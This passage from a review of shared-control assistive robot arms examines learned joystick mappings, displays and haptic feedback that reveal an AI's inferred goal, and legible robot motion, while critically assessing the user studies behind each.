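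Experience with other devices had mixed effects. People who already steered a robot arm with a joystick found it hard to adjust, partly because the arm no longer moved along fixed axes. The two who drove their wheelchairs with smart glasses and head movements had the least trouble. All participants thought they could master the system at home, but their estimates of the training needed ranged from a few hours to several weeks. A one-hour session at a fair provides little evidence of how experienced users would cope with changing mappings.

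Many participants were unsure what the arm would do if they followed an arrow, especially when the movement was curved or included a rotation. Some lost track of new suggestions. So a preview helps only if the user can understand it. A user who can't is in the same position as those who pressed the button in 2022 without knowing what would come next.

At the end of their study, Goldau and colleagues asked participants how much automation they would like, from 0 for fully manual control to 10 for a fully autonomous robot. The most common answer was 5. The other answers were spread fairly evenly over the lower levels, and nobody chose the highest ones. Participants said they wanted to remain independent of technical devices but agreed that some automation would be helpful or even essential given their physical limitations.

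This is more direct evidence about what the intended users want than most earlier studies provide. But it comes from only one question, and people who are unsure often choose the middle of a scale. The participants had also just spent up to an hour with a system of intermediate automation and had not tried an autonomous one. They experienced only one arrangement, so their answers do not show whether they would rather approve each new mapping or let the software change it. Some did ask for manual control alongside the suggestions, which the 2024 laboratory system had offered but the one at the fair did not.

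## Can a learned input mapping be predictable?

When software suggests a new mapping for the user to accept or decline, the mapping changes at a definite moment. Other learned mappings change continuously as the arm moves. Losey, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019) introduced such a mapping in *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions*. A neural network compresses the movements of a seven-DoF arm into the two axes of a joystick, and what each axis does depends on the arm's current position. The user never has to switch modes, but there are also no fixed modes to memorize.

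### Two axes for stabbing and cutting

Losey, Jeon and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots*, use the example of eating tofu. With standard modes, cutting off a piece and stabbing it takes four mode switches, even if every movement is right the first time. With latent actions, one axis would ideally control stabbing and the other cutting.

To train the system, a caregiver takes hold of the arm and guides it through reaching, cutting and stabbing. The software records the positions of the joints (the state, s) and how fast each joint moves (the action, a). It then trains two connected neural networks. The encoder compresses each recorded movement into two numbers, z. The decoder, φ, tries to rebuild the movement from those two numbers and the state. Training minimises this sum:

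‖a − φ(z, s)‖² + λ × (how far the values of z stray from a standard bell curve)

The first part is the error in the rebuilt movement. The second penalizes irregularly scattered values of z, so that a slight tilt of the joystick is less likely to cause a sudden large movement. λ sets the weight of the second part.

When a person uses the arm, the joystick replaces the encoder. The decoder continually turns the arm's state and the user's push into seven joint speeds. When the fork is far from the plate, a push moves it towards the food, because that is what the caregiver did from there. The same push might cut the tofu when the fork is above it.

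The system learns these meanings without anyone programming them, and Losey and colleagues warn that the learned movements do not always correspond to anything as simple as "stabbing". The movements can be even stranger without good demonstrations. Tao and colleagues quote a finding from an earlier experiment with a system that needed few demonstrations: "users were confused when the unsupervised robot learned unexpected behaviors".

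### What can a user count on?

The 2019 paper requires a usable mapping to have three properties. In the formulas, T(s, a) is the state the arm reaches when it starts in state s and makes movement a.

Controllability means that for any two states in the demonstrations, sᵢ and sⱼ, some sequence of pushes z₁ to z_K takes the arm from one to the other:

s₀ = sᵢ, sₖ = T(sₖ₋₁, φ(zₖ, sₖ₋₁)), s_K = sⱼ

Without it, a user could understand what every push does and still be unable to reach the tofu. But the definition requires only that a sequence of pushes exists, and a person may not be able to find it.

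Consistency means that the same push has a similar effect in nearby states:

d(T(s₁, φ(z, s₁)), T(s₂, φ(z, s₂))) < ε when ‖s₁ − s₂‖ < δ

Here d measures whatever matters for the task, such as the tilt of a cup, and ε and δ are small distances. If consistency fails, a user who holds the joystick to the right may see the arm go right, then left, then right again.

This property helps prediction the most, but only locally. Suppose the direction in which a given push moves the arm turns by three degrees with each centimetre of travel. The push has nearly the same effect at neighbouring positions, but after 30 centimetres it moves the arm at right angles to the original direction. The user can correct for this along the way but would struggle to plan the whole path in advance.

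Scaling means that larger pushes cause larger movements:

‖s − T(s, φ(z, s))‖ → ∞ as ‖z‖ → ∞

If it fails, a slight tilt of the joystick might empty a glass. Taken literally, the formula applies to infinitely large pushes, which no joystick allows. It also does not require the arm to stop when the user lets go.

Losey and colleagues found a trade-off between regularity and accuracy in simulation. When a simple arm traced a wave, principal component analysis, which ignores the arm's state, gave the most regular relation between push and movement (R² of 0.99, against 0.94 and 0.95 for two networks that used the state). But the networks reproduced the intended movements with less than 4% of the error of principal component analysis. The 2021 paper adds a fourth requirement, that the mapping depend on the arm's situation. Two axes can replace seven only because the movement each one produces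 changes with the situation, which also makes them hard to predict.

### Faster, but not clearly preferred

In the first user study, ten people from Stanford University steered a fork to a position above one of three pieces of food, five times each. They reached the right piece in 44 of 50 attempts. Losey and colleagues compared them with 24 people in an existing dataset who had done the same task with standard modes and several levels of blending. The latent-action group succeeded more often, and it was significantly faster than people using the most effective level of blending, in which the robot's share α was about 0.67.

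The two groups were different people, and the test treated each person's attempts as independent, which overstated the certainty of the difference. The researchers had also trained the network on demonstrations of the task, so the task suited the method.

The second study is a fairer test because 11 people used both systems. They made a mock apple pie by pouring eggs and flour into a bowl, adding an apple and stirring. Standard control used two joysticks and a button that switched between moving and turning the robot's hand. Latent actions used one joystick and a network trained on less than seven minutes of demonstrations.

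People finished significantly faster with latent actions, used the joystick less, and rated the task as easier and the robot's movements as more natural. Their ratings of the controls' consistency did not differ significantly between the two methods. They also did not clearly prefer latent actions, and said they enjoyed the greater freedom of standard control.

One participant accidentally turned the arm upside down while trying to pour flour and could not steer it back. The demonstrations included no such position, and the latent actions became erratic there. Controllability covers only demonstrated states, so a mapping can be controllable and still leave the user stuck outside them. *Conformalized Teleoperation* (2024) describes a learned controller that also estimates the uncertainty in its predictions of the movement the user wants, which might allow a warning before the user gets stuck.

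In 2021, Losey and colleagues added blending and made the mapping also depend on the AI's belief. While the AI is unsure which food the user wants, the user's pushes move the fork between the foods. Once the AI is confident, the same pushes control fine movements at one of them. The user can see where the fork is but not what the AI has inferred. In simulations, users who changed their minds late got stuck at the wrong cup because no push led to the other one any more. The researchers reduced the problem by rewarding the network in training for keeping every goal within reach.

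Two disabled men with several years' experience of assistive arms tried this version from home, over a video link. Each took more than five minutes to prepare a dessert with standard control and less than two with the new system. One said, "I wasn't sure right off the bat what the joystick directions meant", but found them intuitive after a minute or two. People can evidently learn such a mapping by using it, at least for a short task. However, the blending may account for much of the time saved.

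### Asking users what a push should do

The axes a network finds may not match what anyone expects. In the 2019 studies, the researchers rotated the axes by hand to suit the joystick. Li, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning User-Preferred Mappings for Intuitive Robot Control*, instead added a small network that translates each person's pushes into the decoder's inputs. They showed the user a robot movement and asked which push should produce it. Participants answered 7 of these questions for steering around an obstacle, 10 for pouring, and 30 for reaching and pouring.

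So few answers cannot cover every position of the arm. Training therefore also rewards three properties that Li and colleagues assume everyone expects. Consistency is similar to the property described above. The other two are, for a push h and the hand movement Δx that it causes:

proportionality: Δx(αh, s) = α × Δx(h, s)

reversibility: T(−h, T(h, s)) = s

In these formulas, α is a scaling factor, not the robot's share of control, and T gives the state after a push. Pushing the joystick half as far should move the hand half as far, and pushing it the opposite way should undo a mistake. With α at 0, proportionality also implies the missing rule that the hand stays still when the joystick is centred.

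Ten volunteers in their twenties tried the original axes, axes learned from their answers alone, and axes learned from their answers plus the three expectations. With the last version, they were fastest on average, took the shortest paths and spent the least time undoing their own movements. They also rated it significantly higher on every question. With the axes learned from answers alone, some could not get around the obstacle because no push moved the arm the way they wanted. The study shows that alignment improves latent actions, but it did not include standard modes, so it does not show whether aligned latent actions are better than a simple mapping.

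Exact reversibility also conflicts with a mapping that depends on the arm's position. If a push to the right takes the arm somewhere with a different mapping, an equal push to the left will not bring it quite back. Przystupa, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning State Conditioned Linear Mappings for Low-Dimensional Control of Robotic Manipulators*, limit the error by having the network produce a table of numbers, H(q), for each set of joint positions q. A push a followed by its opposite then gives:

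q₁ = q₀ + H(q₀)a

q₂ = q₁ − H(q₁)a = q₀ + (H(q₀) − H(q₁))a

Training limits how quickly H changes between positions, by a factor L, so that:

‖q₂ − q₀‖ ≤ L‖a‖ × ‖q₁ − q₀‖

If L‖a‖ is 0.4, reversing a displacement of 10 degrees leaves at most 4 degrees. The paper calls this "soft reversibility". The arm also stops when the user lets go, because the table is then multiplied by zero.

The researchers compared this linear mapping with a conditional autoencoder, the type of network that Losey and colleagues used. Fourteen people poured beans from a cup into a bowl. They succeeded about as often with the linear mapping as with standard modes, but significantly less often with the autoencoder. The standard modes required about 18 mode switches. The autoencoder sometimes moved the arm when nobody was touching the joystick, even though its training had rewarded proportionality and reversibility. In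 an earlier test with 13 people, some steered the arm outside the demonstrated positions, where every push of the joystick seemed to move the hand further from its target.

### Going where the gripper points

*Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) keeps explicit modes and needs no training data. The user has a joystick that tilts along two axes and twists. In translation mode, tilting it forward moves the hand horizontally in the direction the gripper points, tilting it sideways swings the wrist to change that direction, and twisting it moves the hand up or down. In rotation mode, the hand follows the joystick's tilt by up to 45 degrees and returns when the user lets go. Leaving the mode fixes the new angle.

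Eleven non-disabled people aged 22 to 28 each tried this system, standard mode switching, and a learned mapping. The table gives the average completion times in seconds.

| Task | Point and Go | Standard modes | Learned mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a banana to a bowl | 62.9 | 106.9 | 51.2 |
| Pouring cereal | 107.0 | 135.9 | 145.8 |
| Opening a cabinet | 60.4 | 93.0 | 183.5 |
| Overall | 76.8 | 111.9 | 126.8 |

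Point and Go differed significantly overall from both the learned mapping and standard modes. People also felt more in control with it than with either alternative. They found mistakes easier to undo with it than with the learned mapping, but not significantly easier than with standard modes.

The learned mapping was the linear one by Przystupa and colleagues, not the original latent actions. It used two joystick axes and no modes, while the other systems used three axes and two modes. Wang and colleagues suspect that two axes gave people too little control for the harder tasks. They also do not describe the demonstrations the mapping was learned from, which its quality depends on. The comparison therefore does not show that learning makes a mapping unpredictable.

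The cabinet task also accounts for much of the learned mapping's poor average. Across the other two tasks, the learned mapping averaged 98.5 seconds, compared with 121.4 for standard modes. On the banana task it was also faster than Point and Go, though not significantly.

Users of Point and Go had trouble with the cereal task, where they needed to aim the box's opening rather than the gripper. Some also missed being able to move the gripper straight sideways. Keeping a new wrist angle seems to require holding the joystick tilted while pressing a button, which many people who need an assistive arm could not do. Wang and colleagues did not test the system with experienced users of such arms.

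*Giving Sense to Inputs* (Rajapakshe, Odobez and Senft, 2025) also uses a fixed rule, for a robot that follows a demonstrated route while the user corrects it. Pushing right moves the robot's hand to the user's right, and pushing forward moves it forward over a table but up in front of a wall. Even this rule needed testing, because people in a pilot study expected the same push to have opposite effects on sideways-facing surfaces to their left and right.

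Twenty people without disabilities then took 220 seconds on average to move objects with the new version, compared with 259 seconds with the earlier one, and reported a lower workload. The new version also had smoother routes and a longer reach, so the rule may not be the only cause of the improvement. Three wheelchair users completed the same task, but they tried only the new version.

### When is a simpler mapping easier to understand?

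A mapping can change and remain predictable if the user can see what it depends on. In Point and Go, "forward" changes whenever the gripper turns, but the user can see where the gripper points and work out what a push will do. The decoder's output, by contrast, depends on all the joint positions, through a rule it learned from recordings the user may never have seen.

Explaining a learned mapping may not be enough if users cannot apply its rule themselves. In *Investigating the Benefits of Nonlinear Action Maps in Data-Driven Teleoperation* (Przystupa, Gidel and colleagues, 2024), 15 people tried standard modes and three learned mappings. The researchers explained where the learned movements came from and showed participants videos of them. Participants still tended to steer straight for the target, even when a more complex movement seemed more likely to succeed. Workload did not differ significantly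 between the four systems. The researchers also suspect that retraining can change a mapping, in which case both the explanation and the user's habits would be out of date.

A simple mapping is therefore better when the user has to plan several movements ahead, recover from mistakes or do something nobody demonstrated. This is an inference, because none of these experiments compared a simple mapping with a learned one that showed users what each push would do.

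A learned mapping makes more sense for a task that someone repeats every day, if the demonstrations cover it well and switching modes is slow. Someone who would otherwise cycle through seven modes with a sip-and-puff switch has much more to gain than a student with a three-axis joystick. The user still needs a way back to standard control, which Losey and colleagues also recommend for unfamiliar tasks. Standard control would have let the participant whose robot arm was upside down turn it back over.

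## What should displays and sounds tell the user about the AI?

When neither the arm's movement nor the feel of the joystick reveals what the AI is doing, the system has to show it another way. The table lists five things it could show, using the example of an arm with a cup and a bottle in front of it.

| Information | What the user learns | Possible display |
|---|---|---|
| Active mapping | Which way the arm will move after a push | An arrow on the gripper |
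| Inferred goal | Which object the AI is steering towards | A box around the cup |
| Full belief | How likely the AI considers each object | "Cup 60%, bottle 40%" |
| Planned path | Which route the AI will take | Images of the gripper along the way |
| Strength of assistance | How much of the movement comes from the AI (α) | A bar or a number |

If the AI only changes the mapping, the user mainly needs the arrow. In blending, the user also needs to know where the AI is heading. According to *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (Alonso and de la Puente, 2018), transparency is commonly defined as understanding what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. No single item in the table covers all three. For example, a box around the cup shows why the arm is moving, but not which way it will go around the bottle.

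### Arrows, lights, speech and vibration

Pascher and colleagues sketched several ways to show the active mapping. Lights on the arm's joints can show which joints will move, which suits experienced users who know what each joint does. Arrows can show a single direction, and a cloud of points can show every position within reach. A virtual copy of the arm, called a "ghost", can show the movement before the real arm makes it.

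An augmented-reality headset can draw an arrow on the gripper, pointing where the gripper will go. Smart glasses are lighter and easier to set up, but the ones the group used show only a flat symbol, separate from the robot, and the user has to work out which movement it stands for. *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues, 2023), a review of 77 papers, also found that information detached from its location takes an extra mental step to interpret. However, only 13 of those papers concern robot arms, and the review excluded robots that simply copy a person's commands. The user of an assistive arm has to steer while reading the display, unlike someone who meets a mobile robot in a corridor and only has to read its signal.

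Vibration can show the direction of a movement while leaving the eyes free. For *HaptiX* (Pascher, Franzen and colleagues, 2023), 14 students wore a glove with small motors that tapped three points on the hand in turn. Such taps feel like something hopping across the skin, an illusion known as the cutaneous rabbit. The path across the hand gave the horizontal direction, and the number of taps at each point gave the slope (up, down or level). In the better of the two versions that used taps, participants typically identified 93% of both the horizontal directions and the slopes. In a third version, which used smooth vibration of varying strength, they identified 78% of the directions and 57% of the slopes.

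The researchers scored direction and slope separately. If the errors were independent, people would get both right about 87% of the time. A cue of four taps at each of three points lasts about two seconds with the published timings, and an arm moving at 5 cm per second travels more than 10 cm in that time. The participants sat still with nothing to steer, so the study does not show whether anyone could follow such cues while operating a robot. Some people with spinal cord injuries have little feeling in their hands and would need the motors elsewhere on the body.

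Vibration may work better for simpler messages. In *Semantic Haptic Feedback Enhances Dexterous Robotic Teleoperation*, Huang, Aseeri and colleagues (2026) use wristbands with abstract patterns for only two kinds of message, confirmations and exceptions. Forces on the controls convey momentary corrections well because people respond to them by reflex, according to the background section of *Multimodal Shared Autonomy for Social Navigation Assistance of Telepresence Robots* (2022). But in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026), while seven participants preferred a device that gave physical feedback, five preferred an ordinary joystick, which they found simpler and more familiar.

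### Showing the goal, or the path as well?

*Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (Brooks and Szafir, 2020) tested whether people accept more help when they can see what the AI intends to do. Twenty-seven participants used a game controller to steer a robot's arm to four objects on a table, while the AI inferred the goal and blended its commands with theirs. All of them wore augmented-reality headsets. One group saw nothing about the AI. A second group saw a sphere around an object whenever the AI calculated a probability above 50% that it was the goal. A third group saw the sphere and images of the gripper at points along the AI's planned path.

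Each person grasped the objects without assistance and then with the AI's share α at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.99, in random order. The researchers measured acceptance of assistance as the percentage of each successful grasp during which the user gave no input. The table gives averages over the three levels of assistance.

| Display | Grasp without user input | Predictability (1 to 5) | Usability (0 to 100) |
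|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 2.22 | 63 |
| Goal | 39% | 2.26 | 65 |
| Goal and path | 58% | 3.15 | 77 |

People who saw both the goal and the path let the AI steer for significantly longer than those who saw neither, and found the robot significantly more predictable. Seeing only the goal made no significant difference to either measure. Usability ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. Brooks and Szafir use "legibility" for knowing the AI's goal and "predictability" for being able to anticipate its movement. They conclude that users need both before they willingly give up control.

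The evidence for "both" is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers compared each display with no display, but not the two displays with each other. The 19-point difference in acceptance falls just short of significance after the usual correction for three comparisons (p ≈ 0.07, by a rough calculation from their figures). No group saw the path without the sphere. Since the path ends at the object, it also shows the goal, so the path alone might have been enough.

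Some people may also have let go of the controls to look at the images, rather than to accept help. Handing over control is a good decision only if the AI has the right target, and the measure does not account for that.

Still, the path might have mattered in this experiment because the arm did not always head straight for the object. The AI followed grasps that an expert had demonstrated, with two or three intermediate points. Brooks and Szafir had suspected that users would take such a detour as a sign that the AI had misunderstood them, and a sphere around the right object does not explain the detour.

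### Four kinds of feedback on one controller

In a newer experiment, *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) kept the AI the same and changed only what people saw or heard. The 25 participants, recruited on a university campus and with an average age of 28, steered a robot arm with a game controller under six conditions: manual control, shared control without feedback, and shared control with each of four kinds of feedback.

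- Sparse visual feedback showed a camera image on a tablet, with a box around the object the AI considered most likely.
- Rich visual feedback put boxes around all the candidates, with names, confidence scores and colours from red (low) to green (high).
- Sparse spoken feedback named the new object whenever the AI's prediction changed.
- Rich spoken feedback gave the name and confidence score of every object that scored above 40%.

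After the robot grasped an object, the feedback switched to the places where the user might want to put it down. Participants practised with all six versions and then used each for two tasks. In the shelving task, they put bottles and condiments on two shelves. In the sorting task, they picked three pieces of recycling out of six objects in a cluttered space and put each in the right bin.

The researchers measured alignment as the proportion of time the AI's inferred goal matched the goal the task required. All four kinds of feedback improved alignment significantly in both tasks compared with shared control without feedback, and they did not differ significantly from one another. Showing the whole belief therefore had no clear advantage over showing the most likely goal.

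This seems to conflict with Brooks and Szafir's finding that showing the goal alone changed little. But the AI in the newer study always steered straight towards its target, so anyone who knew the goal also knew the path. The studies also measured different things. A box on a screen can help people get the AI to aim at the right object without making them more willing to let go of the joystick.

### Does more information create more trust?

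Participants rated their trust in the robot on a scale from 1 to 7. In the sorting task, sparse visual feedback raised the average from 4.56 to 5.52, a significant increase. No other kind of feedback raised trust significantly in that task, and no kind did in the shelving task.

Belsare and colleagues conclude that the effect of feedback on trust depends on the task, but their figures do not clearly support this. Sparse visual feedback, a single box, raised trust by 0.88 points in the shelving task (from 4.40 to 5.28) and by 0.96 points in the sorting task. The increase in the shelving task did not remain significant after correction for multiple tests, but the simplest reading is that the box raised trust by a similar amount in both tasks.

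More trust is an improvement only if the robot's performance justifies it. The inference software was the same in every version of shared control, so the display did not make the AI better. But alignment improved, so the robot headed for the right object more of the time, and some additional trust was probably reasonable. The experiment does not show whether people would stop trusting the display when it showed high confidence in a wrong inference.

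Preferences changed more clearly between the tasks. The table gives the percentage of the 25 participants who chose each version as their favourite.

| Version | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 4% | 8% |
| Shared control, no feedback | 8% | 4% |
| Sparse spoken | 12% | 16% |
| Rich spoken | 0% | 8% |
| Sparse visual | 24% | 48% |
| Rich visual | 52% | 16% |

Support for rich visual feedback fell from 13 people to 4, while support for the single box rose from 6 to 12. The published totals do not show who changed their minds, but the drop in support for rich feedback would be statistically significant under any combination of individual changes consistent with those totals. One participant liked seeing the confidence scores while shelving because they revealed the robot's "thought process", but did not look at the labels or numbers while sorting.

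The researchers attribute the change to clutter. With six objects on the table, the rich display has up to six boxes, names and changing numbers, and the user has to find the important one while steering. This is plausible, but experience could also explain the change. The paper describes a random order for the six versions but not for the two tasks. If everyone did the shelving first, they may have used the numbers to learn how the AI worked and no longer needed them by the time they sorted the recycling.

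The numbers may also have been less informative than they looked. In Belsare and colleagues' 2025 version of this controller, confidence is a weighted score, not a probability, so 60% confidence does not mean the AI is right 60% of the time. A belief display with accurate probabilities might be more useful.

After both tasks, participants rated visual feedback significantly higher than speech for understanding the robot's plan and for trust. People can glance at a screen when they choose, but they have to follow speech as it is spoken, and the AI's plan may change before the sentence ends. One participant found the rich spoken version so distracting that they "couldn't concentrate on the task at all". A few preferred short announcements because they could keep their eyes on the arm, which may matter more for someone who cannot easily turn their head towards a tablet.

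### Did feedback reduce corrections?

Belsare and colleagues also report that feedback reduced "corrective inputs", which they measured by counting how often the AI's inferred goal changed during a trial, not how often users overrode the robot, as the term suggests. They argue that these changes must come from the user's steering because the software and the objects stayed the same. But the inference also depends on the arm's position, which changes throughout the trial. If the hand passes the bottle on its way to the cup, the inferred goal can switch between the two even while the user pushes steadily in the same direction.

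The opposite can happen too, because the 2025 score gives more weight to distance than to steering:

confidence = 0.3 × agreement + 0.7 × e^(−distance)

Agreement is 1 if the user pushes the joystick fully towards the object and falls with the cosine of the angle as the push turns away from it. Suppose, with invented positions and distances in metres, that the cup is 25 cm from the hand, the bottle is 10 cm away, and the directions to them are 30 degrees apart. The user pushes straight towards the cup:

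cup: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.78 = 0.85

bottle: 0.3 × 0.87 + 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.89

If the AI predicts the bottle when the user wants the cup, the study would count no corrective input until the prediction changes, however hard the user struggles. Fewer changes therefore mean a more stable prediction, but not necessarily less work for the user. The paper reports neither completion times nor the amount of joystick input, which would show whether users had an easier time.

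Better alignment is ambiguous as well. A user who sees the box around the bottle might push 30 degrees past the cup, away from the bottle:

cup: 0.3 × 0.87 + 0.7 × 0.78 = 0.81

bottle: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.78

Now the box jumps to the cup and alignment improves, but the user had to steer in the wrong direction to make the AI choose the right object. In cases like this, the user has adapted to the algorithm, and the AI is no better at interpreting ordinary steering.

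People can adapt in this way. In an experiment in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024), participants used a robot to pick up a cup even though its "assistance" pulled away from their goal. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (Aronson and Short, 2024) points out that people steer differently when assisted, contrary to what some assistance methods assume.

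Adaptation can still be worthwhile, because a brief push past the cup may be much less trouble than a long struggle with the robot, and without the box the user would not know to push. But exaggerated steering requires fine control of direction, which a sip-and-puff switch does not offer, so a display that helped students work around the algorithm might only show someone using that switch that the AI was wrong.

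### A display changes how people steer

If what people see changes how they steer, an AI that interprets their steering should take the display into account. Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, first tested whether this happens. Twenty-five people online watched a robot arm start to move and chose whether to guide it or let it continue. Another ten steered a real arm. Both groups gave significantly less input when they could see the probability the AI assigned to each object.

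The paper also concludes that people with a display are more likely to intervene when the robot has the wrong goal. That would be an important benefit, but its reported statistical tests cover only the overall reduction in input. Less input is good if the AI is right, but could be a sign of complacency if the AI is wrong.

The researchers then changed the AI's model of the user. In the standard model, every push costs the user effort, whatever the AI believes. In the new one, the AI multiplies this effort by the probability b it has displayed for the goal:

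cost = change in distance to the goal + b(goal) × size of the push

The idea is that users who can see the AI's goal will push if it is wrong but have little reason to push if it is right. Suppose the screen shows an 80% probability that the user wants the bottle and a 20% probability that they want the cup. The user then makes a push of size 1 that brings the hand one unit closer to the cup and no closer to the bottle. In the standard model, the cost of this push is 0 for a person who wants the cup and 1 for a person who wants the bottle. In the new model, the costs are −0.8 and 0.8. The larger difference makes the push stronger evidence for the cup. With the sensitivity β in the paper's formula set to 1, the cup's probability rises to 40% in the standard model and to 55% in the new one, so the push makes the cup the more likely goal only in the new model.

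Twelve people compared the new method with standard shared control, with and without a display, in three kitchen tasks. They needed significantly fewer inputs with the new method and rated it higher for control, assistance, prediction and adaptation. However, the method also raises α step by step whenever the user lets go, which may explain some of the improvement. The new model assumes that users have seen the display. If they were looking at the food instead, the AI would infer too much from an ordinary push.

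### When the user looks away

*Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (Mullen, Mosier and colleagues, 2021) presents a system for people who do not watch the robot all the time. An augmented-reality headset shows the path to each likely goal, and the path fades as the AI rules out that goal. When the AI needs guidance, a wristband squeezes the user's wrist and vibrates to suggest a useful direction, such as up or down.

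The wristband should not interrupt the user every time the AI is uncertain. At each moment, the software calculates how much worse its next movement would be than the best movement for each goal, weighted by the probability of that goal:

C = sum over all goals of b(goal) × (value of the best movement − value of the AI's movement)

It alerts the user only if C exceeds a threshold. Suppose the AI is carrying a cup towards two equally likely shelves, one 10 cm above the hand and the other 10 cm below it. At 50 cm from the shelves, moving straight ahead is almost right for both. If a movement is 1 cm long and its value is minus the squared remaining distance, as in the paper, C is about 2. At 5 cm, the AI is as uncertain as before, but moving straight ahead is now a poor choice for either shelf, and C has risen to about 12.

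Ten people tried this system while playing a game on a screen that faced away from the robot, so they could not watch both. They also tried the headset alone, the wristband alone, and a window on the game screen that showed the AI's belief and text alerts. With the headset and wristband together, they spent significantly less time steering than with any alternative and taught the AI their goal more efficiently. They also scored higher in the game when they wore the wristband, with or without the headset.

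The headset alone did not reduce steering time compared with the on-screen window, and several people found it uncomfortable. Mullen and colleagues suggest that a screen and a wristband together might work about as well. For someone who uses a robot arm all day, a tablet on the wheelchair is probably more realistic than a headset.

### How much should the user see?

The best default for blending is a single mark on the object the AI has inferred as the user's goal, close to where the user is looking. In the study by Belsare and colleagues, this mark was enough to improve alignment and was the only kind of feedback that significantly increased trust. The planned path is worth adding when the robot will take a detour. For an arm that moves in a straight line, the path gives the user little new information and covers part of the view.

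Showing the AI's full belief, with a percentage for each possible goal, is more useful when people are learning how the AI works or have to help it choose between two objects. It gets in the way when there are many possible goals, when the percentages change quickly, or when a voice reads them out. A system could hide the percentages until the user asks for them, although on a device with one switch even asking takes extra effort. Sounds and vibrations are better for moments when the user has to act, such as a change of goal or a choice between shelves.

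None of these experiments tested a display of the AI's share of control. Such a display could help when the user knows the goal but cannot tell how firmly the AI will hold to it. A related study, *Visualizing Impedance Control in Augmented Reality for Teleoperation* (2026), gives some reason for optimism. It showed 17 people the position a robot was trying to reach, which is normally hidden, and how far away the robot was, which determines how hard it pushes. They lifted objects 24% faster with this display, in a task that required them to regulate force. The display made no difference when they slid objects, and their workload did not change significantly.

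Belsare and colleagues call for tests with people who have motor impairments. These users may be less able to look back and forth between an arm and a screen, and may have more reason to avoid misunderstandings that take many switch presses to correct. They would also use the display for months, and might eventually want less information than students do in their first hour.

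## Can the robot's own movement show what the AI has inferred?

A person steering a robot arm has to watch it, so if its path showed which object the AI had inferred as the target, the user would not need to look at a screen as well. Ordinary robot movement often fails to show this, even when it looks natural. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) explains why by distinguishing predictable motion, which is what an observer who knows the robot's goal expects to see, from legible motion, which lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

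### Why the expected path can be ambiguous

Predictability depends on P(path | goal), the probability of a path given the goal. Legibility depends on P(goal | path), the probability of a goal given the path so far. Bayes' rule connects the two, but legibility also depends on how well the path fits other goals. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) point out in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* that the most predictable path is also the most legible one if it would make no sense for any other goal. If a cup stands far to the left and a bottle far to the right, an arm that heads straight for the cup is both predictable and legible. If they stand close together, the straight paths to each start out much the same.

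Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, model the observer's inference. They assume that people judge a robot's path much as an AI judges a user's steering, so a long detour on the way to an object counts against that object. If people expect the shortest path and all goals are equally likely at first, the formula is:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ e^(−detour)

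detour = distance travelled + shortest distance still to go − shortest distance from the start

In an invented example, both objects are 30 cm ahead of the hand, with the cup 5 cm to the right and the bottle 5 cm to the left. If the hand moves 10 cm straight towards the cup, the detour is zero for the cup and only 0.8 cm for the bottle, so the cup's probability is 69%. If it instead moves 10 cm at 30 degrees to the right of straight ahead, the detours are 0.9 cm for the cup and 3.2 cm for the bottle, and the cup's probability rises to 90%. The second path adds slightly to the route to the cup, but it signals the cup more clearly because it adds much more to the route to the bottle.

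### How much exaggeration do people understand?

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction online with 432 people, who watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot or a human reaching for one of two neighbouring objects. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal, and they tended to be right earlier when the movement bent away from the other object. The difference was small, explaining about 2% of the variation in scores. Other participants rated how well each movement matched their expectations. The direct path scored higher for the dot and the human, but not for the robot. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected the robot to reach, each described a different path.

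A second experiment used the dot to compare seven amounts of exaggeration. Moderate bending made the goal clearer, but further bending brought no additional benefit. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. They were less confident about the goal with the most extreme path than with the moderate one, and more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither object. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how far a legible path may depart from an efficient one. In one of their simulations, exaggeration also brought the legible path much closer to an obstacle than the expected path, because the obstacle's side was farther from the other object. An arm that works near someone's face would need a strict limit on exaggeration.

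*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, compared legible and predictable motion using a real robot in a shared task. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and 18 people had to work out which one and fetch the matching tea ingredients. When the cups were close together, people recognised the target 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion. When the cups were far apart, the type of motion made no difference. The whole task did not become significantly faster, partly because some people looked back to check their guess.

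These participants found the legible movement no less expected, even though it was less direct. In an online follow-up without the guessing task, however, about 70% of 16 people chose the direct movement as the one that matched their expectations. People may therefore accept a bent path as natural when it helps them, which is encouraging for an assistive arm used every day.

### Revealing a guess about the user's goal

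In the tea task, the person had to discover the robot's goal. In shared control, the goal is the user's own, and the user has to find out whether the AI has inferred it correctly. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts legible motion to this situation. If the arm bends clearly towards the cup, a user who wants the cup can stop steering, and a user who wants the bottle can correct the arm immediately. With a direct path, both would have to keep steering until the arm came close enough to show which object it was reaching for.

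The movement is harder to interpret than in the tea task because the user also produces part of it. Suppose the user pushes straight ahead and the AI's command bends 30 degrees to the right. If α, the robot's share, is 0.4, as it is at the start of a movement in Liu and colleagues' system, the arm moves only 12 degrees to the right. A user with an unsteady hand might not know whether the AI or their own push caused the change in direction. The arm follows the full 30-degree bend only when the user lets go of the joystick.

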